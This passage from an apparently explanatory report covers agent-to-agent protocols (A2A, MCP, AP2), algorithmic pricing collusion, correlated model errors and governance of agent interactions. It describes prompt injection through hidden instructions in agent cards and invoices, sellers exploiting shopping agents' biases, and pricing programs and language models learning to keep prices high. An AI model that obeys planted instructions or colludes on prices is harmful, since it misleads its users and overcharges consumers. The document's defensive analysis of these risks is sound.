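| Cancelled | The personal agent called off the request in time | Yes |
| Rejected | The hotel's agent declined the request | Yes |

The personal agent can learn of a change by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open, or leaving an address to which the hotel's agent sends updates. The last option suits slow work, for instance when hotel staff have to approve a late arrival the next morning. If the hotel's agent asks which bed to book, the task waits while the personal agent replies or asks the traveller.

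When the booking succeeds, the hotel's agent returns an artifact (A2A's term for what a task produces), in this case a confirmation with the dates, price and booking number. The completed task can't accept further messages or be cancelled. If the traveller changes her mind a week later, her agent has to open a new task asking the hotel to cancel the room, and can use a shared label to group it with the old one. A badly designed agent could confuse cancelling a task with cancelling a reservation.

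The personal agent never sees the hotel agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The A2A specification lists this as one of the protocol's guiding principles. Competitors can work together without exposing how their products function, and the hotel can replace its model without telling anyone. The traveller's agent therefore has to judge the hotel's agent from its card, its replies and any information it has from other sources.

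### How the Model Context Protocol differs

The hotel's agent can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to look up free rooms. Anthropic introduced MCP to connect AI applications to tools and data, and the protocol now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation as well. Each MCP tool has a name, a description and a defined set of inputs. The hotel's agent might call a room-search tool with two dates, get back a list and then decide what to do with it.

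When the personal agent hands over a piece of work through A2A, the hotel's agent decides which steps to take and can ask questions or refuse. An agent that calls a tool through MCP keeps control of the work and uses the tool for one step. In the hotel example, the personal agent delegates the booking through A2A, and the hotel's agent carries it out with tools it reaches through MCP.

It is not always clear from the protocol whether a second AI system is present. A developer can put a whole agent behind an MCP tool. If a tool for searching rooms passes the request to a language model that chooses which rooms to recommend, the call directly connects two AI systems, even though it looks like a database lookup. A company could also put a few fixed rules behind an A2A card, and the personal agent would then be exchanging messages with a program that has no model. Counting the uses of each protocol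 would therefore give only a rough measure of how often AI agents deal with each other.

### Recording what the traveller authorised

A2A doesn't handle payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works alongside it and is meant to address a problem with purchases made by agents. Payment systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a trusted site, so a shop that receives an order from an agent can't tell whether the customer authorised it. A customer who later disputes the charge may have no way to show what she did authorise.

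AP2 records authorisations in signed documents called mandates. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. The specification treats the agent as "a potential attacker", so ordinary code must do all the checking, whatever models the companies use elsewhere.

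If the traveller is at her screen, the procedure is close to normal online shopping. The hotel sends a signed offer, she sees the final booking and its price, and she approves both. The approval screen must not depend on a language model, since a model could misstate what she is signing.

The procedure changes if she wants the agent to book while she is asleep:

1. The traveller approves limits in advance, such as the dates and a maximum of €300. Her signed approval, an open mandate, also contains a public key with which others can check the agent's signature. It should expire as soon as is practical.
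2. The hotel sends the agent a signed offer, for example two nights for €280.
3. The agent fills in mandates for that exact offer and signs them. Each contains a hash of the offer, a short code computed from its text that changes if anyone alters the text.
4. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate against her limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The hotel checks that the checkout mandate matches its offer and her limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this purchase.
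6. The hotel and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If the hotel raised the price to €380 after the second step, the hash would no longer match. If the agent had accepted an offer of €380, the payment check would fail because that is above her limit. The hotel has to sign its price before it receives the mandate, so it can't use her limits to set the price. An agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the last one. This rule is meant to stop one approval from paying for several rooms.

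In a dispute, these documents can show what the traveller approved, what the hotel offered and what the agent signed. They would settle whether the agent exceeded €300, but they would be much less useful if she had asked for a quiet room and got a noisy one. Each type of limit needs a defined method for checking it, and that method is harder to define for quietness than for price. AP2 also leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

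Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its standards for signing in without passwords. An alliance group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is writing its own specifications for purchases by agents, starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard, so the final standard may differ from version 0.2 of AP2. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover approval for one agent to pass its authority to another. If the traveller's agent hired a specialist travel agent to make the booking, AP2 wouldn't yet define how her approval should reach that second agent.

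AP2 gives only limited support to the idea that agents will deal mainly with other agents. Its designers expect the shopping agent to use a language model, but the merchant, the payment processor and the company holding the payment details may all run on ordinary code. A hotel could therefore accept thousands of bookings from agents without having one of its own.

### Honesty, competence and authority

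A criminal could copy the hotel's card and change only the address for requests. The traveller's agent would then send her dates, and perhaps her money, to the wrong place. Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card so that a reader can detect changes, but Ghumare stresses that a valid signature doesn't show whether the organisation that holds the key can be trusted. A dishonest hotel can also sign its card, and its agent can then use valid A2A messages to claim that a room overlooking a car park has a sea view.

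The card can be dangerous even before any booking starts. The personal agent's model reads the descriptions and example requests on it, and an attacker can hide instructions there, such as an order to ignore cheaper hotels. Ghumare advises developers to treat every card as untrusted. That advice is hard to follow, because a model that has to read a card to judge it is still exposed to any instructions hidden there.

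An agent's competence is no easier to check. A skill on a card has a name, a description, some tags and some examples, all written by the agent's provider. Two hotels could both list "group bookings" even if one handles parties of fifty and the other makes mistakes with more than three rooms. The protocol has no common definition of the skill and no standard registry of agents. A personal agent could rely on reviews or past results, but someone else would have to collect them.

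The least settled problem may be whether the hotel's agent can make a deal that binds the hotel. The agent might promise free breakfast and a 4 p.m. checkout, for example. A2A's authorisation checks establish which operations a caller may perform, such as reading a task, but not which promises the hotel has allowed its agent to make. A task can pause to wait for authorisation, but the pause itself grants none, and an approval obtained during it doesn't automatically cover later requests.

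AP2's signed offer comes closer, because the hotel signs a price and a list of what it is selling. The traveller has good evidence for the breakfast if it is in the offer. If the hotel's agent mentioned it only in a message, she has a record of the words but may still have to argue about whether the agent was authorised to promise it. A cautious personal agent could refuse to rely on any promise missing from the signed offer. Hotels would then have to keep their offers complete, including awkward details such as local taxes and what happens when a guest arrives a day late.

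Google is extending the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a retail standard, to hotel bookings. Hotels' terms are more complicated than those of most shops, and Hospitality Net's *Hotels in the cart* asks whether such a standard can handle hotels' rules on cancellation, pricing and which company counts as the seller. The last of these matters when something goes wrong, because a guest whose assistant booked a hotel through a travel site needs to know which company owes her a refund.

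The protocols can still be useful despite these gaps. Companies traded by letter and telephone long before anyone could verify that a caller was honest, relying on contracts, reputations, deposits and courts. Agents will probably need equivalents. Until those exist, companies will have good reason to connect mainly with partners they already know. Better protocols could therefore increase the number of planned links without creating many between companies that don't know each other. How agents bargain with unfamiliar counterparts is a separate question that experiments can address.

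### Closed platforms and an open web of agents

In *The Agentic Economy* (2025), Microsoft researchers Rothschild, Mobius, Hofman and colleagues treat access between agents as a question about markets as much as technology. They describe assistant agents, which act for consumers, and service agents, which act for businesses, and expect direct exchanges between the two to make communication much easier. For example, a traveller's assistant could put detailed questions to fifty hotels, which few people would do by telephone.

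Their argument depends on a distinction between unscripted and unrestricted interaction. Unscripted interaction means that agents can handle requests nobody planned for, such as a question about storing a cello. Better language models and protocols can make this possible. Unrestricted interaction means that any assistant may approach any service agent, which depends on who controls access and what terms they set. Even if A2A worked perfectly, the traveller's assistant could still be unable to reach most hotels.

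The researchers contrast agentic walled gardens with an open web of agents. In a walled garden, a platform decides which assistants and businesses can deal with one another. On an open web, a new assistant could find and contact any willing business, much as a new browser can open any public website. The open version would help a small hotel that can't afford to advertise, provided assistants judged it on its rooms and price. It would also expose the hotel to fraudulent or badly built assistants. A platform owner can test agents, expel bad ones and compensate customers, and can charge a lot for this.

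Hotels may get a mixture of the two. UCP is an open standard, and Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe it as compatible with A2A, MCP and AP2. But Google plans to use it first for hotel booking in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. In May 2026 Google named Booking.com, Expedia Group and Accor among its partners for this, according to PPC Land's *Google expands UCP to hotels, food delivery and three new countries*. Google has invited other businesses to join a waiting list and says they will keep their customer data and relationships. Any developer could write an assistant that uses the same standard, though Google would decide which hotels appeared in AI Mode and in what order.

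Companies can also support an open standard while blocking particular agents. Slides from September 2026 list Amazon and Meta among UCP's supporters (Handa, 2026), but Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent that same month. A common protocol could help such an agent identify itself, but the companies would still have to negotiate who gets to influence the customer, or a regulator would have to decide.

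Open standards could also lead to less contact between agents than their supporters hope. UCP's functions correspond to ordinary hotel operations such as making a booking, so a hotel may be able to join by connecting its existing reservation system. If most hotels do this, one assistant could book rooms at thousands of them through UCP and rarely deal with another developer's agent. Hotels would have more reason to run their own agents if travellers' assistants started asking for things a reservation system can't handle, such as a discount for a longer stay or storage for a large instrument.

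## The view that separate systems already affect one another

A traveller's assistant could affect other travellers' assistants even if hotels connect only their reservation systems and the assistant never exchanges a message with another AI system, because the assistants all book from the same supply of rooms. If fifty assistants book rooms in Lisbon for the same weekend, the hotels' pricing software will probably raise its rates, and the next assistant will pay more or choose another date.

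People who hold this view think that such indirect links are already common, and that the lack of a direct link is poor evidence that two systems are independent. They also worry that, as Hammond and colleagues point out, developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) similarly warned American security agencies about a class of accidental failures in which AI systems that were developed and tested separately behave in damaging, unexpected ways once they interact. This can happen without anyone combining the systems on purpose, and some of the systems may belong to an ally or an adversary.

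Much of the best evidence comes from prices, because sellers publish them and researchers can record how one seller's price follows another's.

### Two booksellers

In 2011 a researcher in a Berkeley biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at more than $1.7 million each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, describes how he tracked the prices and worked out the rules that set them.

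Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), and ten rounds multiplied them by about 10.8.

| Full rounds after the first sighting | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
| --- | --- | --- |
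| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |
| 10 | about $18.65 million | about $23.70 million |

Eisen recorded the first of profnath's prices, and the other figures are calculated from the two multipliers. These calculated figures closely match the rest of his account. He saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57, less than two dollars from the calculated figure. It peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

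Neither rule would have caused trouble by itself. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath would have kept its price at $99.83 and bordeebook at $127.06. A programmer who tested either rule against fixed prices would have found nothing wrong. The prices kept rising because each rule used the other's output as its input and the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook had multiplied by 1.001 instead, the product would have been about 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly.

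Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He suspected that bordeebook didn't own one and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer at a price high enough to cover buying the book elsewhere. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then dropped to $134.97.

In this episode, two programs clearly affected each other without exchanging a message, but it is a single case, and probably nobody paid those prices. Automated pricing was common soon afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites the same study as a sign that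 a substantial share of the competition there is between bots.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether programs that learn their own rules could end up colluding. Researchers had begun to discuss this worry around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026).

To economists, sellers collude when they keep prices high by punishing any seller who lowers its price, so that a price cut is unprofitable. High prices alone aren't enough, because two badly designed programs might both overcharge by mistake, and either could then earn more by charging less. Human sellers usually need to talk to arrange collusion, and competition authorities mostly look for such talk. Tacit collusion is the same arrangement without any communication.

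Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

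Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts relative to current profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random to learn, and does this less often over time.

In the main experiment, two simulated firms sold competing products that cost 1 per unit to make. Under ordinary competition each would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both would charge about 1.9. In every period the two firms' pricing programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, and each based its choice only on the two prices from the period before. Each program therefore faced 225 possible situations and had to learn a value for each of 3,375 combinations of situation and price. The programs started with no information about the market, had no instructions to collude and could not send each other messages.

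The researchers then measured the firms' profits on a scale from 0% for the competitive level to 100% for a monopoly. Across all the learning speeds and rates of random trial in their main grid, profits ended up between 70% and 90%. For the settings they examined most closely, the average over 1,000 runs was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To test whether this was collusion, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. The programs had learned to punish a cut briefly and then return to higher prices. When both had settled on 1.78, for example, the rival lowered its price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54, whether the first cut had been large or small. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The first cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it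 by 3% to 4% on average, and more than 95% of such cuts lost money.

Two further tests support that reading. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore can't punish rivals, charged close to the competitive price. Programs that gave future profits much less weight (a δ of 0.35 instead of 0.95) earned only 16% on the profit scale, not far above the 12% that could arise because the competitive price wasn't among the 15 available. High prices caused by clumsy learning should have persisted in both tests.

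It is harder to judge how far this applies to real shops. With settings in the middle of the range, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that would be about eight years, although prices began to rise much earlier. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the skill may not carry over well. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

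The fall after the swap matters most for whether systems stay separate. Each program had learned to deal with one particular rival, so replacing that rival changed what the program earned and then what it did. The two programs were strongly linked even though they had no way to send each other messages. The simulated market was much simpler than a real one. Both firms ran the same type of algorithm, and neither had lasting changes in its own costs. Such changes would have made it hard for a rival to tell a price cut that reflected lower costs from an attempt to win customers.

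### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for similar effects in a real market, German retail petrol. Pricing software became widely available to petrol stations there in 2017. Germany publishes stations' prices, so both the researchers and the software could track them.

The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil costs and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed sharply within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met that condition, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

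Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station that expects better business may also be more likely to buy it. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for encouragement from head office, which doesn't depend on one station's prospects. This is sensible, but works only if head office didn't change something else that affected profits at about the same time.

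In an article of the same name, two of the researchers report that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by roughly 15% (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The published study found no increase for stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where none did. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated increases of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both versions found the same pattern.

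That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station understand its own customers. A station with no competitors should have gained from that too, and a station in a two-station market shouldn't have needed its rival to adopt before it gained. Once every station in a market had adopted, a station also became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, while its response to price increases didn't change. This looks much like the punishment in the simulations, but a policy of matching rivals' cuts would look similar.

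The study is good evidence that pricing software in competing businesses can change what customers pay, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to collude by themselves. The researchers never saw the software, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

They also don't know whether competing stations used the same product. If they did, its supplier could have gathered data from all of them and steered them towards high prices without the stations' programs learning about one another. American tenants made a similar claim against RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords. More than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused it of helping owners coordinate on higher rents.

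### Language models as sellers

A seller can now have a language model set its prices without a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues put such models in charge of prices in simulated markets. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they tested whether the models would charge more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and what would cause it. The models did reach high prices, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high.

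Real competitors differ from one another more than two copies of one simulated seller do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines agents that differ in patience and in how much they know about rivals' past prices. In its model, unequal patience makes high prices harder to sustain. Suppose a price cut would earn an agent 10 extra today but cost it 2 in every later period. An agent with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 values that future loss at 38 (2 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05), so it keeps its price. An agent with a δ of 0.5 values the loss at only 2, so it cuts. A single impatient seller may therefore bring prices down for everybody.

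Language models also make the evidence harder to interpret. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that their training text includes textbooks on competition among a few sellers. Two models might therefore both set high prices because they learned the same economics, even if neither had learned anything about the other. Researchers could test this by replacing one model with a seller that ignores its rivals. If the remaining model kept charging the same price, it was probably following its training text.

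### The 2010 flash crash

Indirect links can also do damage within minutes. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. That September, two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reported that a large investor had started an automated program in an already nervous market to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts whose value follows share prices. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

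High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and then began selling them rapidly to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster, even though the other programs were mostly trading the same contracts back and forth. Prices began to recover after the exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds.

The selling program treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. That rule might have been reasonable on a day when other programs behaved differently. As with the booksellers, the problem came from how the programs' rules interacted. These programs weren't AI agents, so the crash is direct evidence only about fast automated systems in a shared market, and it applies to agents only by analogy.

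### Many services on one model

Two services can also fail together when neither affects the other. Suppose a blind user photographs a medicine label with an app that describes images, then checks the answer with a second app. If each app misreads 2% of labels and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.04% of labels. If both apps run on the same model and make the same mistakes, both will be wrong on 2% of labels, fifty times as often. The second app would then add almost no protection, and the user couldn't easily tell, because the apps have different names and come from different companies.

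If twenty insurers use twenty unrelated models to read claims, a model that misreads one kind of medical certificate will affect only one insurer's customers. If all twenty use the same model, the error affects everyone with that certificate, and a customer refused by one insurer can't expect a different result from another. An outage at the model's developer would also stop all twenty at once. The average number of errors could be the same in both cases, or lower if the shared model is better.

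Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly similar errors even when their developers and designs differed.

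Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A wrong option can be especially tempting, or the answer key can be mistaken, so that good models agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. The models are also older than those now in use. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that two models' errors are independent just because different companies made the models. Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of the agreement, but comparing answers can't establish this.

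### When one system's text misleads another

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text. Developers can label the two differently and train the model to respect the labels, but the model still has to interpret everything it reads. It can often check a claim only against more text, some of which may come from other models.

An innocent error can spread from one system to another. Suppose a hotel's web page, written by a model, wrongly puts the beach five minutes away. A travel site's model summarises the page and describes the hotel as "beachside". A traveller's assistant reads both pages and recommends the hotel because they agree, treating one mistake as two independent pieces of evidence. If the hotel's model later updates its page from the travel site, the mistake may look better supported than before. Office agents that work from shared documents can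 pass on errors in the same way.

Small losses of accuracy also add up. If each summary in a chain keeps 95% of the accurate claims in its source accurate, and nothing corrects the errors, about 77% will still be accurate after five summaries (0.95 to the fifth power). Each summariser might look quite reliable when tested alone, and someone who reads only the last summary would have to check the original to find the errors.

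People can also write text to mislead agents, for example by hiding instructions in a web page or an agent card. A seller can do this without hidden instructions if it can find out which descriptions a shopping agent favours. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso of what it calls vertical tacit collusion, in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents. This leaves consumers worse off, even though the platforms and sellers have made no agreement.

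### Whether all software interacts

A sceptic could object that this view stretches "interaction" to cover all software. Nearly every program uses a market, a network or a web page that some other program also uses. A smart thermostat changes the demand for electricity, which may change the price and therefore when somebody else's car charges. If that counts as interaction, hardly any systems are separate, and the claim that they affect one another is true but uninteresting.

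The objection is partly right. Indirect links are not unique to AI, and the booksellers' rules could have run in a spreadsheet. But some pairs of systems have no link even by this broad standard, as with the spam filter and the picture describer around 2020. Where links do exist, they differ in strength. One thermostat changes the price of electricity too little to notice, whereas a new rival cost the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment most of their extra profit.

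It also helps to reserve "interaction" for cases in which at least one system responds to what another does. Two apps that misread the same label because they run on the same model are not interacting. Their errors have a common cause, and each app would make the same error without the other. Several of the cases in this debate involve either interaction or a common cause, and some may involve both.

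| Case | Response to another system | Common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two booksellers | Yes, by fixed rules | Not needed |
| Simulated Q-learning sellers | Yes, and each learned its response | Both used the same type of algorithm |
| German petrol stations | Probably, since stations began matching cuts faster | Possibly, if competitors used the same software |
| Language models that set prices | Possible | Possible, through similar training text or instructions |
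| The 2010 flash crash | Yes, through volume and price | A nervous market that day |
| Apps that run on one model | No | Yes |
| A model misled by another's text | Yes, by the reader, though the writer may never respond | Not needed |

In the strictest sense, a system adapts when it changes its own rules after experience with another system. Only the simulated Q-learning sellers clearly did this. The petrol stations' software may have done so too, since suppliers of such software advertise that it learns from results. The booksellers' programs and the selling program in the flash crash responded to others but never changed how they responded.

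The distinction affects how a developer could find a problem in advance. Thorough tests of one model can reveal a fault that every app built on it will share, but testing profnath's program alone would not have revealed that it could help push the price of a book above $23 million. That depended on a second program that profnath had never seen and probably didn't know existed.

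## The view that rules should decide which systems may connect

People who want rules for connections between AI systems think companies, standards bodies and governments can decide which systems connect, on what conditions, and how far the damage can spread when a connection goes wrong. Their view doesn't depend on systems staying separate or assume that contact will spread everywhere. For example, Amazon ran the marketplace where the two booksellers' programs set their prices. If it had required a person to confirm any price above $10,000, the book about flies would never have reached $23 million, and Amazon wouldn't have needed to know how either program worked.

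This is mostly a claim about what should happen, but it also depends on a factual claim, that such rules would work.

### Accidental and planned agent economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They describe such an economy by whether it arises by accident or by design, and by its permeability, which is how much the agents' markets and the human economy affect each other.

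| | Highly permeable | Nearly sealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By accident | Millions of travellers' assistants start paying for hotels with their users' bank cards | Agents swap computing time among themselves because banks won't give them accounts |
| By design | A regulator lets agents allocate water among the farms of one district | An insurer tests claims agents on simulated customers with play money |

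The water scheme is one of several pilots Tomašev and colleagues propose. The other cases are invented, though the researchers mention that practical difficulties in trading with people could partly seal off an agent economy without anyone planning it. They also expect that regulators may require sealed testing in risky sectors but not in others.

They assume, without trying to prove it, that on the present course an agent economy will form by accident and be highly permeable, meaning that agents will take part in the ordinary economy. They worry that something like the 2010 flash crash could then spread from the agents' markets to everybody else. They don't recommend sealing the agent economy off completely, because it would be useless if it exchanged nothing with the human one.

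A currency that only agents use would be a compromise between full separation and unrestricted connection. Suppose two travellers' assistants want the same hotel room. The assistant whose user cares less about the room could give it up in exchange for agent currency, then spend that currency on something its user wants more. If prices in this market became unstable, the losses would at first be in agent currency, and supervisors could pause its exchange into euros. The currency would give much less protection if anyone could convert it instantly and without limit.

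No single organisation controls permeability. If one bank refuses to exchange the agent currency and nine others accept it, the markets are still connected. Tomašev and colleagues therefore see a collective action problem, which makes the accidental outcome more likely. This also complicates the view that institutions can set the boundary, because many would have to do so together.

Permeability is also different from separation between AI systems. A nearly sealed market could contain thousands of agents from different developers in constant contact. If the seal held, it would protect people outside the market without separating the systems inside it from one another.

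### One insurance claim under three kinds of governance

Reid and colleagues start from the more practical question of who can enforce a rule when two agents meet. Their three tiers differ in the minimum governance that any two of the interacting agents share. To compare the tiers, suppose a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen and the repair costs £1,800, but the insurer's claims agent ends up with a figure of £18,000.

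In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. The insurer's triage agent reads the customer's letter and passes the claim to the claims agent, which the insurer also runs. The insurer can make the triage agent fill in a fixed form, with fields for the policy number, date, amount and supporting documents, so that the claims agent doesn't have to interpret prose. If the triage agent still misreads the amount, staff can compare the letter with both agents' records, find the mistake, change the triage agent's instructions and test the two agents together again.

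In the second tier, several organisations agree to follow the same rules. Suppose the insurer joins an exchange where its claims agent deals with repair firms' agents, and a plumbing firm's agent quotes £18,000. The insurer can't inspect that agent to see whether the figure is a mistake or an attempt to overcharge. It has to rely on the exchange's agreement, which might require members to keep records and accept rulings on disputes. Either the members or the exchange's operator may have written these rules. The plumbing firm gains from a high price and the insurer from a low one, a conflict that didn't exist between the insurer's own two agents.

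In the third tier, nobody governs the whole system. The customer's personal agent completes the insurer's online form and attaches an invoice for £18,000. The insurer may not know that it is dealing with an agent, who developed the agent, or whether the customer has seen the figure. It has a contract with the customer but no agreement with the agent's developer. Reid and colleagues say the default in such settings is distrust, so the insurer has to check the invoice as if anyone could have written it.

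| What the insurer can do | It governs all the agents | Members share agreed rules | Nobody governs the whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit what its own agent pays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the other agent's instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Read the other agent's records | Yes | Only as far as the agreement allows | No |
| Test both agents together before use | Yes | If the other member cooperates | No, because it doesn't know which agents will turn up |
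| Shut down the other agent | Yes | No, though the operator may be able to suspend it | No, it can only stop responding |
| Take a dispute to someone with authority over both sides | Yes, its own managers | Yes, through the agreed procedure | Only a court, if it can identify the other party |

Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. But customers are starting to send agents to services built for people, so an insurer can end up in the third tier without choosing it.

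The usual ways of enforcing rules also work less well on agents. The threat of dismissal or a fine can deter a clerk from dishonesty, but it doesn't deter an agent that may exist for only a few minutes. Reid and colleagues conclude that some identifiable party should be responsible for what each agent does. An insurer can arrange that for its own agents, but it needs help from others to know who is responsible for an unfamiliar agent from outside.

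### Identifying agents, shaping contact and undoing harm

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose tools for this. They define agent infrastructure as shared technical systems outside the agents that influence how agents deal with others. They compare it to traffic lights and roundabouts, which supplement driver training by making accidents less likely even among imperfect drivers. In an earlier interview, *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, Chan told the podcast host Daniel Filan that outside measures are a backup in case developers under competitive pressure don't adopt safety measures for the agents themselves, or those measures fail in new situations.

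Some of the proposed tools tie an agent's actions to an accountable party. In the burst-pipe case, a trusted service could confirm the customer's identity and link it to her agent. Because thousands of other people may use the same product, the service has to link her identity to the particular running copy, or instance, that she is using. If her agent starts helper agents to collect invoices, its identifier can be used to link them to it. A certificate could also list the agent's tools, how much a person supervises it and how it handles sensitive information. The insurer could then refuse to deal with agents that lack a certificate, much as browsers warn people about websites without a secure connection.

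A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't carry out the checks it claimed. One study found that websites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without its certification. A badly run certification scheme for AI agents could likewise attract untrustworthy developers who want to look respectable.

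Other tools control how systems interact. One is the agent channel, a separate entrance such as an interface that only agents use. If a malicious message started spreading from agent to agent, the insurer could close the channel while people kept filing claims through its website. Chan and colleagues suggested attracting agents to such channels with faster service and higher limits. They thought this might be urgent, because agents would have less reason to use a special entrance once they could manage ordinary websites. Shopping agents that work through a customer's browser can already use those websites.

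An oversight layer flags unusual actions and lets somebody intervene, for instance by holding any payment above £2,000 until an employee approves it. A commitment device enforces a promise between agents. For example, the insurer's agent could place £1,800 with a third party, which releases the money to the plumber once the pipe is fixed. Software can hold and release the money automatically, but it needs a reliable way to confirm the repair.

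The remaining tools detect harm and undo it. Agents could file incident reports about other agents, which would be especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. Somebody would have to filter out false reports, which agents could also write in large numbers. A rollback reverses an action, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent payment. Rollbacks can't undo physical damage, such as a flooded kitchen, and they might make users less careful about supervising their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could pay an insurance premium for access to rollbacks, or bear part of the loss.

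These proposals still need to be researched and built, and Chan and colleagues say that tools for tracing an agent don't determine who is liable for what it did. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could treat a group of coordinated agents as one accountable entity, as it treats a company. That would help when a loss arises from several agents' actions and no single agent is at fault. But unlike a company, a group of agents that came together for one claim would have no money to pay damages unless the law made their principals contribute.

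### What governments and standards bodies have adopted

In the United States, government work on agents' identities has so far produced mainly research plans and guidance. In early 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, launched an initiative on agents. Its priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

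A NIST centre also published a concept paper in February on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, its premise is that each agent should be identifiable instead of working anonymously under a shared login. If three of an insurer's agents share a login and one pays a false claim, the payment record won't show which one did. The centre also asked whether an agent should keep one identity or receive a new one for each task. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the centre proposed building on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program use someone's account without their password.

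Booth and colleagues (2026) published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on NIST's website on 27 October, after more than 600 responses. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved when the stakes rise, and the agent should leave a record that it can't alter.

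The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. This matters in a confused deputy attack, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing authority that the outsider lacks. For example, an invoice might contain hidden instructions for the claims agent to pay £18,000. If fixed rules outside the agent cap its payments at £2,000, the payment fails even if the instructions fool the agent's model.

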